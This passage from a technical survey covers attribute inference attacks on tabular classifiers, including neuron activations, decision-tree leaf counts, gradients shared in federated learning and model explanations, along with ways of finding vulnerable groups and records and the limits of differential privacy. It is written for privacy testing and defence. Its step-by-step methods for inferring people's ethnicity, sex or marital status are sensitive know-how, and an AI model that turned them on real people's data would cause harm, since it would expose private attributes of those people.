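| Census19 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

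The neuron attack did worse than imputation on both datasets with 5,000 auxiliary records, but better with 500 or 50. Unlike CAI and WCAI, it doesn't use the person's true class, so comparing it with an imputer that sees only the known columns is fair in that respect.

The imputer is a weak baseline, so comparing against it overstates the gains, though they are still large after correction. On Census19 with 500 records, the neuron attack beat the imputer by 57 points, but an attacker who used only 50 of them could impute at about 0.55, which would cut the gain to about 27 points. On Texas-100X with 50 records, the imputer did worse than random picks, so 19 points is a fairer estimate of the gain than 23.

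It is unclear how much of the gain requires white-box access. Jayaraman and Evans's black-box attacks used only the network's confidence in the true class, which is one of 100 scores for each Texas-100X patient. The network computes all 100 scores from the last hidden layer, so an attacker model trained on the full confidence vector might recover much of the information in that layer's activations. The case for white-box access is stronger on Census19, where the network has only two classes.

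### Why the gain depends on the auxiliary data

The network contains population patterns that the attacker may have too few records to find alone. The neuron attack uses the attacker's records only to choose and weight ten neurons, so it scores about 0.5 on Texas-100X with either 50 or 5,000 records.

Relying on the network also limits the attack. The network was trained to predict surgical procedures, which does little to preserve information that helps only with ethnicity. An imputer with 5,000 records can use the columns directly and overtakes the attack.

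Surprisingly, 50 records are enough to choose the neurons. In a sample that small, about one in 60 uninformative neurons would show a correlation above 0.3 by chance, or about nine of the 512 in the two hidden layers. Several of the ten chosen neurons could therefore be uninformative. The attack may still work because many neurons carry some information about ethnicity, so even a poor selection includes a few useful ones.

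Skewed auxiliary data can have the same effect as scarce data. In the Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, about 20% of patients are Hispanic, compared with 28% overall. With 5,000 records from those hospitals, imputation scored 0.44 and the neuron attack 0.49. With 5,000 records from the busiest hospitals, where 30% are Hispanic, imputation scored 0.63 and the neuron attack stayed at 0.49. On Census19, skew didn't help the attack with 5,000 records, because imputation scored about 0.90 whether the records came from the most or the least populous areas.

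Similar scores on members and non-members would suggest that the neurons reflect general patterns rather than memorised individuals. Jayaraman and Evans found nearly equal scores, but they compared the two groups only for networks trained with differential privacy, which is meant to make members and non-members hard to tell apart. Their result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary networks.

Jayaraman and Evans have better evidence from retraining. Even with 5,000 auxiliary records, about 76 patients in each run had a neuron score above 0.9 although the imputer gave them at most a 30% chance of being Hispanic. About 39 of them were Hispanic. Jayaraman and Evans removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the network. About 23 of them still met both conditions, although the new network was not trained on their records, and about 11 other Hispanic patients now met them too.

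Memorisation can't explain the 23 patients. It might explain the rest, but two training runs produce different neurons, so some patients would have dropped out even if nobody had been removed from the training data. Retraining on the full data would have shown how many. Jayaraman and Evans describe these patients as confidently identified, but that is too strong because only 51% of the people who met both conditions were Hispanic.

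### Leaf counts in a decision tree

A decision tree has no neurons, but the file may record how many training records ended up in each leaf. Goldsteen, Ezov and Farkash (2020), in *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training*, simplified an attack from 2015 that uses these counts. Their attacker has seen the tree's predicted class for the person's real record and tries both values of a yes-or-no attribute. If only one value reproduces that class, the attacker guesses it. Otherwise the attacker gives each value *t* the score

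score(*t*) = (*n*(*t*) / *N*) × P(*t*)

and guesses the value with the higher score. Here *n*(*t*) is the number of training records in the leaf that the person reaches with *t* filled in, *N* is the number of training records in total, and P(*t*) is how common the value is in the population.

Suppose a tree trained on 50,000 people sends the ward manager to a branch on marital status, with one leaf for married people and one for everyone else. Both leaves predict "under $90,000", so the predicted class doesn't help. The "married" leaf has 200 training records and the "not married" leaf has 600. If 60% of the population is married, the scores are:

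- married: 200/50,000 × 0.6 = 0.0024
- not married: 600/50,000 × 0.4 = 0.0048

The attacker correctly guesses "not married", whereas the population share alone would have led to "married".

The formula counts the prior twice in this example. The two leaves together contain every training record that reached the branch, and 200 of those 800 people are married, so the counts already give a 25% chance of being married. Multiplying by the population share raises it to 33%. If the leaves held 350 married and 450 unmarried people, "not married" would be more likely based on the counts, but the formula would give "married". It is better to compare the counts immediately below the branch on the sensitive attribute and leave out the prior. This also avoids comparing leaves that differ in size only because the tree made more splits on one side.

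Leaf counts give the attacker population statistics from the whole training set, so they are most useful to someone with few auxiliary records. They can also reveal a member's attribute with certainty if the file lists them by class. If every training record in the "married" leaf has an income over $90,000, the ward manager, who is in the training data and earns less, can't be in that leaf and so can't be married. The counts don't rule out marriage for a non-member with the same columns.

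None of this works if the tree doesn't branch on the attribute for that person, because both values then lead to the same leaf. When Goldsteen and colleagues made a tree trained on survey data rely more on the attribute under attack, its accuracy barely changed, but the attacks became more successful. A neural network that guessed the attribute without the tree did about as well as before.

### Why gradient-based inversion doesn't carry over to trees

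Many white-box attacks on neural networks use gradients. A gradient shows how much the model's output changes when each input changes slightly. The attacker starts with a made-up record and keeps adjusting it in the direction that makes the model more confident in a chosen class.

A tree has no useful gradient for such a search to follow. If the ward manager's age changes from 41 to 41.1, she almost always lands in the same leaf and the output doesn't change, so the slope is zero. At a threshold the output jumps, and the slope is undefined. Adding up hundreds of trees produces more steps, but the output is still flat between them.

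Wernqvist and Djeza (2025), in *Reconstructing Private Data from Trained Models*, adapted a gradient attack on face recognition to hospital records. Their target networks predicted a patient's diagnosis. A generator network turned a list of random numbers into a synthetic patient, and the attacker adjusted those numbers until the target network predicted a given diagnosis with high confidence.

Although the targets were neural networks, gradients could not be traced from the target's output back to the random numbers, because the software converted each synthetic patient into a table and back. Wernqvist and Djeza replaced both conversions with a single differentiable calculation, but an attacker can do this only if they know how the target prepares its data. They also tried a search that needs no gradients and note that it could in theory attack XGBoost.

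Their attack produces typical patients for each diagnosis, so it is model inversion, not attribute inference. A tester inferring marital status loses little without gradients, because the attribute has only a few possible values and the tester can try them all.

### Gradients shared during training

Another kind of gradient measures how the model's error changes with each of its weights. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without pooling their records. Each computes this gradient on its own records and sends it to the others or to a central server, where an attacker may be able to read it.

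The gradient can reveal an input column almost directly. In a fully connected network, the gradient for a weight in the first layer is that weight's input multiplied by an error signal, averaged over the records in the batch. Suppose one input is 1 for women and 0 for men. If everyone in the batch is a man, the gradient is zero for every weight on that input.

In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (2024), Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues trained a random forest to infer gender from gradients on the Adult dataset. It reached an AUC of 0.999 and identified 98% of positive cases at a 1% false-positive rate. On a dataset of medical claims, the AUC was 0.81 and the detection rate was 16%. Li and colleagues suspect the attack did worse there because almost a fifth of the patients have their gender listed as "unknown".

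Dropping the sensitive column did little to stop the attack. When Li and colleagues removed sex from the inputs on Adult, the attack's AUC was still 0.992, so the gradients must have revealed sex through other columns.

This attacker has much stronger access than someone who downloads a finished model:

- Each gradient came from a batch of only 16 people, and all 16 had the same gender. The attacker made one guess for the whole batch.
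- The attacker saw a new gradient for the same batch in every round of training, along with the model's current weights.
- The attacker had 1,000 auxiliary records, balanced between the values of the attribute, and could compute gradients on them for practice.

Larger batches made the attack more accurate because the differences between the 16 people average out while the shared attribute remains. Real batches usually contain both men and women, so these scores don't measure how well an attacker could infer the gender of one person in a mixed batch.

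To combine the rounds, the attacker multiplies the probabilities from each round and divides out the extra copies of the prior:

P(*t* | all rounds) ∝ Π P(*t* | round *i*) / P(*t*)^(*R* − 1)

where *R* is the number of rounds. If a third of people are women and two rounds each give a 60% chance that the batch is female, the combined chance is 82%. The formula assumes that, once the gender is known, the rounds are independent. They aren't, because the same 16 people produce every gradient, so the combined probability is likely to be overconfident.

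The attacker knew none of the people's other columns, and was in that respect weaker than usual. Li and colleagues compared the attack with guessing the most common value, so the results don't show whether it does better than imputation from the other columns. Many rows in Adult contain "husband" or "wife", and an attacker who could read those rows could infer the attribute without the gradients.

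### What explanations reveal

Some services explain each prediction with numbers showing how much each column raised or lowered the score. People who have no access to the model itself can use these numbers to learn some of its inner workings.

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained attacker models to infer race and sex from four kinds of explanation. One of them, Integrated Gradients, calculates a column's contribution as

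(person's value − average value) × average slope

where the slope is averaged along a straight line from the average person to the real one. Suppose the model takes sex as an input, with men coded as 1 and women as 0, and 67% of people are men. The first factor is 0.33 for every man and −0.67 for every woman. If the slope has the same sign for everyone, the sign of the contribution reveals the person's sex, and the attacker needs only a simple rule.

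The table shows F1 scores for attacks on Integrated Gradients and on predictions, first with race and sex among the model's inputs and then without them. The Law dataset covers law students, and the Credit dataset covers credit card applicants.

| Dataset and attribute | Explanations, attribute included | Predictions, attribute included | Explanations, attribute removed | Predictions, attribute removed |
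|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Adult, sex | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS, race | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Credit, race | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Credit, sex | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Law, race | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Law, sex | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations reveal more than predictions. The table supports this for Adult and COMPAS when the model takes the attribute as an input, but explanations and predictions reveal nearly the same amount when it doesn't.

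Many of the high scores are also less impressive than they look, because flagging everyone scores well when a value is common. If a share *p* of people have the value, flagging everyone gives an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). About 90% of the people in the census data are white, so flagging everyone as white scores 0.95, slightly more than the 0.94 the attack scored with race removed. About 81% of the COMPAS defendants are men, so flagging everyone as male scores 0.90.

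F1 can also hide a real signal. With race removed from the COMPAS model, F1 is 0.65 for the attack on explanations and 0.64 for the attack on predictions. But the attack on predictions flagged nearly everyone, and 48% of the people it flagged had the sensitive value, compared with 57% for the attack on explanations. Explanations also gave higher precision than predictions for sex on Adult, at 79% against 69%.

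Duddu and Boutet argue that the attack isn't just imputation, because the sensitive attributes are almost uncorrelated with the other columns, and that the model must have memorised the information. Both claims are doubtful. Their paper reports a correlation of 0.01 between sex and income on Adult, but Li and colleagues report one of about 0.20 in magnitude for the same dataset. The target model also can't have memorised the records of the people under attack, because none of them were in its training data.

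*SoK* proposes a stricter test, which defines the leakage from an explanation as the attacker's score with the explanation minus the same attacker's score without it, given the same auxiliary data and number of queries. Duddu and Boutet took their scores for predictions from work by Aalmoes and colleagues, so the attackers may have differed in more than whether they used explanations or predictions. Duddu and Boutet's experiment also lacks the comparisons with class frequencies and proxies that *SoK* calls for. *SoK* nonetheless accepts that explanations outperformed predictions in the settings they studied.

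The four explanation methods in that experiment need a model with gradients, so the results don't carry over directly to boosted trees. Shapley values, another common kind of explanation, can be computed for trees. *SoK* describes an attack by Luo and colleagues that queries the service to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then infers another customer's data from that customer's explanation. They tested it on neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable.

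For a linear regression, an attacker can work out a person's exact value in a column from its Shapley value, which is the column's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If each year of age adds 0.02 to the score, the average age is 38 and a customer's Shapley value for age is 0.06, the customer is 41. This works even if the customer was not in the training data. An organisation that keeps explanation reports should therefore protect them as carefully as the records they describe.

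### Giving the internals to a boosted attacker

A boosted attacker can take activations as extra columns, alongside the known columns and the model's outputs. The tester fills in each candidate value, records the activations, and includes the differences between candidates as columns too, as with the logits. For networks like Jayaraman and Evans's, three candidates give 1,536 activations per person before counting the differences, far too many for an attacker with 50 auxiliary records.

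One solution is to use only the last hidden layer, much as Tian and colleagues train their white-box attacker on embeddings. Another is to select neurons first, as *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024) does for membership inference. It compares each neuron's activations on members and non-members with five statistical methods, then trains attack models on the neurons that differ most. For attribute inference, the tester would compare people with and without the sensitive value. The tester has to repeat the selection on the training part of each cross-validation fold, because neurons chosen using all the auxiliary records will seem more predictive on the held-out part than they are.

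If the target is itself a set of boosted trees, the internals are the leaves that each record reaches. A model with 300 trees puts each completed record in 300 leaves, and most boosting libraries can list the leaf numbers. These numbers are labels with no meaningful order, so the attacker model should treat them as categories. The tester can also replace each number with the amount that leaf adds to the score, which loses some information but is easier to learn from.

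Leaf counts are also useful inputs, but not every library saves them. LightGBM saves the number of training records in each leaf. For a two-class model, XGBoost instead saves the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter of the number of records. If the model file contains counts, the tester can find the trees that branch on marital status for a given person, calculate the share of married people below each branch, and average the shares. This reduces hundreds of leaves to one column, which the attacker can learn from even with a small auxiliary dataset.

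There is little evidence that boosting helps with any of these inputs. In Jayaraman and Evans's tests, a single decision tree that combined the neuron score with imputation beat the neuron score alone by three points on Census19 with 500 records and by six with 50. On Texas-100X it was one point worse and three points better, well within the variation between runs. Multiplying the two numbers did better than the tree on Texas-100X with 500 records, at 0.62 against 0.51, though those results also varied a lot. The tree also received only one summary of the neurons, so the experiment doesn't test what a boosted attacker could do with the activations themselves.

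Li and colleagues tried several kinds of attacker model on gradients and found that a random forest of 50 trees worked best with small auxiliary datasets, especially at low false-positive rates. This indirectly suggests that tree ensembles can cope with thousands of noisy white-box inputs, but gradients from a batch of 16 similar people carry a much stronger signal than one person's activations.

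A tester can find out whether the internals of a particular model help the attacker by adding a fourth run that includes them to the three-run comparison. If that run scores no higher than the run with full outputs, hiding the internals while still returning full outputs will not protect anyone from this attacker.

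## Finding the groups and records most at risk

An average score may not show that the attacker almost always infers the attribute correctly for one group. In this invented example, the attacker tries to infer whether each of 1,000 people is married, and 100 of them are nurses.

| People | Number | Imputation correct | Attack correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 100 | 60 | 96 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 540 | 522 |
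| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 618 |

The attack beats imputation by only 1.8 percentage points overall, but by 36 points among nurses. If imputation had also been right for 95 of the nurses, their marital status would be just as easy to infer, but access to the model would add almost nothing.

Mehnaz and colleagues found in 2022 that their attacks worked better on some groups than on others, which they called disparate vulnerability. A tester knows everyone's marital status and can look for such groups by measuring the attack's accuracy on each one. But with many small groups, some will look more vulnerable by chance. If an attack's true accuracy is 70% in each of 51 groups of 50 people, the highest measured accuracy will typically be about 84%. The tester should therefore use half of the records to pick the groups and the other half to measure the attack's accuracy on them.

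### Ranking groups by angular difference

An attacker can't measure the attack's accuracy on each group, because they don't know which guesses are right. In 2025, Kabir and colleagues proposed a way to find vulnerable groups without that knowledge. It relies on the model responding more strongly to marital status in groups where marital status and income are closely linked. In one test, they built nine versions of Census19, strengthening the link among women while weakening it among men. The CSMIA and LOMIA attacks became more accurate for women and less accurate for men.

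To measure the model's response in a group, the attacker needs the known columns and true classes of its members, but nobody's marital status:

1. Fill in "single" and then "married" for each person and record the model's confidence each time.
2. Keep only the people for whom the model predicts the true class both times.
3. Plot each person as a point, with the confidence for "single" on the horizontal axis and the confidence for "married" on the vertical axis.
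4. Fit one regression line to the high earners and another to the low earners, and measure the angle between the two lines.

The angular difference is the angle between the two groups' lines. Suppose the high earners' points lie on a line from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 1), because the model is more confident in "high income" when they are married. This line has a slope of 0.5, so it is 26.6° from the horizontal. The low earners' points lie on a line from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 1), which has a slope of 2 and an angle of 63.4°. The angular difference is about 37°. If marital status made no difference to the model, both lines would be at 45° and the angular difference would be zero.

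Many people get a confidence above 0.95 with either status, and they would dominate the result if an attacker averaged the gaps between the two confidence scores. The slope of the line depends more on everyone else.

Kabir and colleagues tested the method on 51 state groups in Census19. They sampled the records so that the correlation between marital status and income ran from 0 in the first state to −0.50 in the last. The ranking by angular difference had a rank correlation of 0.88 with CSMIA's accuracy and 0.91 with LOMIA's, where 1 means an identical order.

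They compared this with an attacker who ranked the states by running CSMIA on separate census data, which gave a rank correlation near zero. No outside data could have revealed the states' correlations, because the researchers had assigned them by each state's position in a list.

On Texas-100X, with ten groups based on patient status, the rank correlations were −0.93 and −0.92, so the order was almost exactly reversed. Kabir and colleagues count a reversed ranking as a success, but an attacker who didn't know it was reversed would target the safest groups. The order probably reversed because the underlying correlations were negative in Census19 and positive in Texas-100X, which swaps the positions of the two lines. An attacker could correct for this by first checking which way the model's confidence moves across the whole dataset.

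Across the 51 states, the model's accuracy did not correlate with how well the attacks worked, so a fairness check that compares accuracy between groups would not show which ones are most vulnerable to the attacks.

### What targeting gains

In a targeted attack, the attacker uses the ranking to choose which groups to attack. The attacker computes the angular difference for the groups in each known column, picks the column where this difference varies most, and attacks the highest-ranked groups until they make up a chosen share of the dataset. The selected columns were state for Census19, patient status for Texas-100X and occupation for Adult.

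The table compares the attacks with two versions of targeted imputation. The ideal imputer's auxiliary data has the same distribution as the training data, while the practical imputer's has a different one. Each imputer picks the groups where it does best on its auxiliary data. The scores are percentages of correct guesses.

| Dataset | Share targeted | CSMIA | LOMIA | Ideal imputation | Practical imputation |
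|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19 | Everyone | 62.6 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Census19 | 5% | 73.3 | 73.8 | 66.9 | 64.3 |
| Texas-100X | Everyone | 61.0 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 51.6 |
| Texas-100X | 10% | 62.8 | 69.7 | 66.8 | 49.0 |
| Adult | Everyone | 70.0 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
| Adult | 25% | 74.8 | 74.9 | 79.8 | 63.9 |
| Adult | 10% | 81.6 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 65.2 |

Targeting raised LOMIA's accuracy by 12.5 points on Census19, 8.2 on Texas-100X and 11.1 on Adult. (Kabir and colleagues report larger figures, such as 20.48% for Census19, because they divide the gain by the original accuracy.)

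Adult is the most realistic of the three tests because its correlations occur naturally, whereas the researchers set those in the other two. On Adult, ideal imputation beat both attacks by five points on the top 25% of people and matched them on the top 10%. The attacks do better than an attacker with unrepresentative data.

A second version of the attack combines several columns, such as occupation, race and sex, to define smaller groups. It reached 87% on a tenth of Adult and 100% on a hundredth of Texas-100X, compared with 78% for ideal imputation in both cases. The attribute inferred on Texas-100X was sex, and one of the columns was the diagnosis on admission. Some diagnoses occur in only one sex, so the perfect score may not require the model.

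These comparisons also involve different people, since each method selected its own targets. In a separate test on Adult, the researchers compared the methods within the same occupations. CSMIA and LOMIA beat practical imputation in the three most vulnerable occupations, but ideal imputation did about as well in two of them.

### From groups to single records

In 2026, Kabir and colleagues shifted the focus from groups to individual records with AttriVET, a tool for the model's owner. It predicts whether an attack will succeed on a record using similar records in the training data, without using the model.

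Two records are neighbours if they have the same class and the distance between their known columns is less than 5. Each categorical column that differs adds 1 to the distance. A numerical column adds the difference divided by the column's standard deviation.

Suppose the standard deviation is 14 years for age and 10 for weekly hours. A man of 55 works 40 hours a week, has the same degree as the ward manager and also earns under $90,000, but has a different job. His distance from her is 1 for sex, 1 for job, 1 for age and 0.5 for hours, which adds up to 3.5, so he is her neighbour.

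A record's neighbourhood similarity is the share of its neighbours that have the same sensitive value:

similarity = neighbours with the same value / all neighbours

AttriVET marks a record as vulnerable if this share is higher than the value's share of the whole training set. If 72 of the ward manager's 400 neighbours are divorced, her similarity is 0.18. If 10% of the training set is divorced, AttriVET marks her as vulnerable.

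That would be a mistake in her case. Of her neighbours, 49% are married and 33% have never married, so an imputer would guess "married", while CSMIA, as shown earlier, guesses "never married". When an attribute has more than two possible values, a value can be more common than usual among the neighbours without being the most likely guess.

Kabir and colleagues tested AttriVET mainly on attributes with two values. The table shows how often AttriVET correctly predicted whether an attack on a neural network would succeed.

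| Dataset | CSMIA | LOMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Census19 | 87.9% | 98.5% |
| Adult | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Texas-100X | 94.3% | 99.3% |

Marking everyone as vulnerable would have been right 66% to 71% of the time, the attacks' success rate. AttriVET's accuracy stayed about the same or rose when one value made up 25% or 75% of the records instead of half. It fell to 84.4% when race had four categories and to 72.9% for WCAI, where marking everyone as vulnerable would have scored 64.4%.

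The drop for WCAI makes sense because AttriVET checks whether CSMIA's guess is the person's real value, and WCAI often guesses a different value. CSMIA guesses the value that makes the model most confident in the true class, which tends to be one that is more common in that class than in the population. WCAI also accounts for how common each value is among similar people.

The researchers tested whether neighbours cause the vulnerability by picking 100 Census19 records at random. For each record, they changed the neighbourhood to an equal mix of married and single people and trained a new model. CSMIA was right for 51% of the records and LOMIA for 49%, compared with 66% and 70% across the original dataset. With 100 records, each result has a margin of error of about ten points, but the fall is too large to be chance. The fall doesn't show that the model was leaking, because the accuracy of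 imputation from those neighbours would also have dropped to 50%.

### The attacker's version

An attacker can't run AttriVET, because it requires the training data and everyone's sensitive attribute. NeighVE, also from the 2026 paper, replaces the real neighbours with artificial ones. The attacker makes 2,000 altered copies of the target's record by changing a few categorical columns at random, classifies each copy with the model, and computes the angular difference across the copies. A large angle suggests a more reliable guess about the target.

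On Adult, about 84% of guesses were correct for the quarter of records with the largest angles, compared with about 70% overall. On Census19, CSMIA was right for 70% of the top quarter and LOMIA for 74%, only about four points above their overall scores. Kabir and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the poor quality of the artificial neighbours. Random changes can produce unlikely people, such as a surgeon who left school at 14, and the model's confidence on these records may reveal little about real people.

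Even on Adult, NeighVE's success may not depend on leakage from the model. In the 2025 tests, ideal imputation selected a quarter of the Adult records and was right for 80% of them.

### How much imputation would find too

AttriVET's rule is very close to imputation. In the main Census19 and Texas-100X tests, each value of the attribute occurs in half of the records, so AttriVET marks people who share their value with more than half of their neighbours. An imputer that predicted each person's value by majority vote among the same neighbours would be right for the people AttriVET marks and wrong for the rest. AttriVET therefore marks people whose attribute someone with the training data could infer without the model.

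AttriVET's published error counts show how well this vote would perform compared with the attacks on neural networks. The last two columns give the share of each attack's correct guesses that the vote would also get right.

| Dataset | Neighbours' vote | CSMIA | LOMIA | CSMIA overlap | LOMIA overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19 | 70.0% | 66.4% | 69.8% | 94% | 99% |
| Texas-100X | 70.0% | 68.6% | 70.4% | 97% | 99% |

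Almost everyone the attacks got right had a value that could already be inferred from neighbouring records. This imputer is stronger than most real attackers because it has the training data, but it may not need much of it. Two Texas-100X records can differ in four of their ten columns and still be neighbours, so a neighbourhood can cover much of a class. AttriVET marked exactly 35,000 of the 50,000 patients, which is also the number whose sex was the more common one in their class, given how the researchers sampled the data. A tester could probably get nearly the same list by checking which value is more common in each class.

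The random forest is an exception. On Census19, AttriVET predicted CSMIA's success against a forest only 77.6% of the time, compared with 97.6% for XGBoost. The precision and recall that Kabir and colleagues report imply that CSMIA was right for about 86% of people when it attacked the forest, 16 points more than the neighbours' vote. About 9,700 of its correct guesses were about people AttriVET had marked as safe. These results count against Kabir and colleagues' conclusion that the type of model has only a limited effect.

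The forest had probably memorised them, since forests often grow trees deep enough to fit individual records. A test on non-members would show whether memorisation is the cause. If it is, AttriVET misses the people for whom the model adds the most.

It may be hard to find such people from the data alone. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tested whether five properties of a text record, including how unusual it was, predicted how easily an attacker could tell that it was in the training data. None was a useful predictor. The result may not apply to tabular classifiers, because the study used text records and differentially private generators.

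The US Census Bureau's researchers looked for vulnerable people in the opposite way to AttriVET. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) focused on people outside their block's majority. As *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains, guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity is always wrong for these people, so a correct guess must rely on other information.

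A tester can do the same with a classifier by looking at the people imputation gets wrong. For a score that covers everyone, the tester can adapt the one that Templ and colleagues designed for synthetic data:

score = (*g* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Here *g* is the probability the attacker assigns to the person's true value. In the original, *b* is that value's share of the population, so the score counts anything the known columns reveal as a leak. The tester can instead set *b* to the probability given by an imputer that has the known columns and the true class. If the imputer gives the ward manager an 18% chance of being divorced and the attacker with the model gives her 70%, her score is (0.70 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.63. Templ and colleagues flag anyone who scores above 0.3.

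A high score from one run could be luck, because both probabilities vary with the auxiliary records and the random start of training. The tester should train several target models, repeat the attack and the imputation with different auxiliary records, and flag the people whose average score stays high.

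## What differential privacy does and does not prevent

An owner who finds that a model has memorised people's records can retrain it so that no single record matters much. Differential privacy is the standard way to do this, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let *A* be a training algorithm that makes some random choices. *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *M* of models it might produce,

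P(*A*(*D*) in *M*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*D*′) in *M*) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ allows for a small chance of failure, and owners usually set it far below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose that 20% of training runs without the ward manager's record would produce a model that assigns a probability of more than 70% to her earning under $90,000. With her record in the data, that share can be at most 22% if ε is 0.1, or 54% if ε is 1.

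### How private training works

Neural networks and logistic regressions learn by repeatedly adjusting their weights along a gradient. Private training changes each adjustment:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit *C*.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to *C*, and use the noisy total to adjust the weights.
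4. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

If the clipping bound *C* is 1, clipping scales a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). Without clipping, one unusual record could move the weights by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide its effect.

The simplest way to track the budget is to add up the steps, so 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 cost 10. A tighter theorem puts the cost of *k* steps at

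ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

which is only about 1.6 for the same 1,000 steps if δ is 10⁻⁵. Later methods are tighter still. As Jayaraman and Evans pointed out in 2019, these methods change the calculation and not the noise, and the real protection depends on the noise. An owner who uses a tighter calculation to reach the same ε with less noise gets a more accurate model but less privacy.

The privacy budget must also cover other uses of the training data, such as choosing a learning rate or computing averages to rescale the columns. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues warn in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) that accounting mistakes and software bugs can also leave a model without the guarantee its owner thinks it has.

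Private versions of boosted trees work differently, by adding noise to the choice of branches and to the leaf values. The experiments below all used neural networks, so they are weak evidence about private trees.

### Why it limits the gap between members and non-members

Suppose an attacker would guess the ward manager's marital status correctly in 50% of training runs if her record were not in the data. The guess depends on the training data only through the model, so the differential privacy guarantee also applies to the guess. Including her record can reduce the attacker's chance of being wrong by at most a factor of e^ε. For ε = 1, that chance can fall from 50% to no lower than 18%, so the attacker is right at most 82% of the time. For ε = 0.1, the attacker is right at most 55% of the time.

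*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* proves that no membership attack on an ε-differentially private model can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. The same limit applies to attribute inference, because an attacker can turn any attribute inference attack into a membership attack with the same advantage by answering "member" whenever the inferred value is right.

At ε = 1, this limit is 1.72, which is uninformative because an advantage can't exceed 1. Applying the definition to wrong guesses as well as right ones gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), ignoring δ.

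| ε | e^ε − 1 | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 147 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 22,025 | 0.9999 |

The differential privacy guarantee does not depend on how the attacker works or what they already know. It also holds for white-box access, because the definition covers the whole trained model, not just its predictions.

### Why it doesn't limit what the model reveals about everyone

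Suppose an organisation has 10,000 high earners in its data and wants to publish how many of them are married. One person can change the count by at most one, so adding random noise with an average size of one is enough for differential privacy with ε = 1. If the true count is 7,200, the organisation might publish 7,201. A reader can then guess "married" for any high earner and be right about 72% of the time, whether or not that person was in the data.

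A private classifier works in much the same way. Its owner wants it to learn how the columns relate to income, and with tens of thousands of records, the noise can hide each person's contribution without obscuring those relationships.

In the hypothetical search for divorced people, the model's outputs improved the attack by 17 points for members and seven for non-members. Differentially private training is meant to reduce the ten-point difference. The seven points common to both groups would shrink only if the noise also damaged what the model had learned about the population, which would usually make it a worse classifier.

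### How much memorisation there is to remove

For many classifiers, the gap between members and non-members may be small to begin with. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that classifiers could be vulnerable to membership inference and still give attribute inference attacks a negligible advantage, even when heavily overfitted.

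Zhao and colleagues explain that membership inference and attribute inference require different comparisons. A membership attack usually has to distinguish a training record from another person's record, which may be very different. To infer a ward manager's marital status, an attacker has to distinguish her real record from copies with the status changed to "married" or "never married". The researchers call this strong membership inference, and prove that an attacker who can't do it can't infer attributes by any method. The five membership attacks they tested, two of them white-box, could distinguish training records from ordinary non-members but not from near-copies.

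The attacks did better when a guess only had to be close to the true value, and these approximate attacks improved as the models overfitted more. This matters for columns like income or weight, where a slightly wrong guess may still violate the person's privacy.

These results concern only memorisation. Zhao and colleagues assume that a real record has near-copies that are about as plausible as the original, which sets aside the information that imputation relies on, such as the fact that "married" is four times as common as "divorced" among people like the ward manager. The random forest trained on Census19, which had probably memorised individual records, also looks like an exception.

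An owner can also reduce overfitting without differential privacy, by using smaller trees, stronger penalties on large weights or fewer passes over the data. This is easier, and in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* the attribute advantage on the warfarin data fell as overfitting fell. But a small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. The same paper describes a training algorithm rigged to hide membership information in image classifiers. On handwritten digits, the larger networks had an accuracy gap of less than two percentage points, yet an attacker who knew the algorithm's secret keys could identify almost every training record. An honest owner wouldn't train a model this way.

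### The 2022 test at a budget of 1

Jayaraman and Evans retrained their networks with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then repeated the neuron attack, which ranks people by the activations most correlated with the sensitive value. The table shows the PPV among the 100 highest-ranked people.

| Dataset | Auxiliary records | Imputation | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
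| Census19 | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Census19 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Census19 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Texas-100X | 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Texas-100X | 500 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Texas-100X | 50 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

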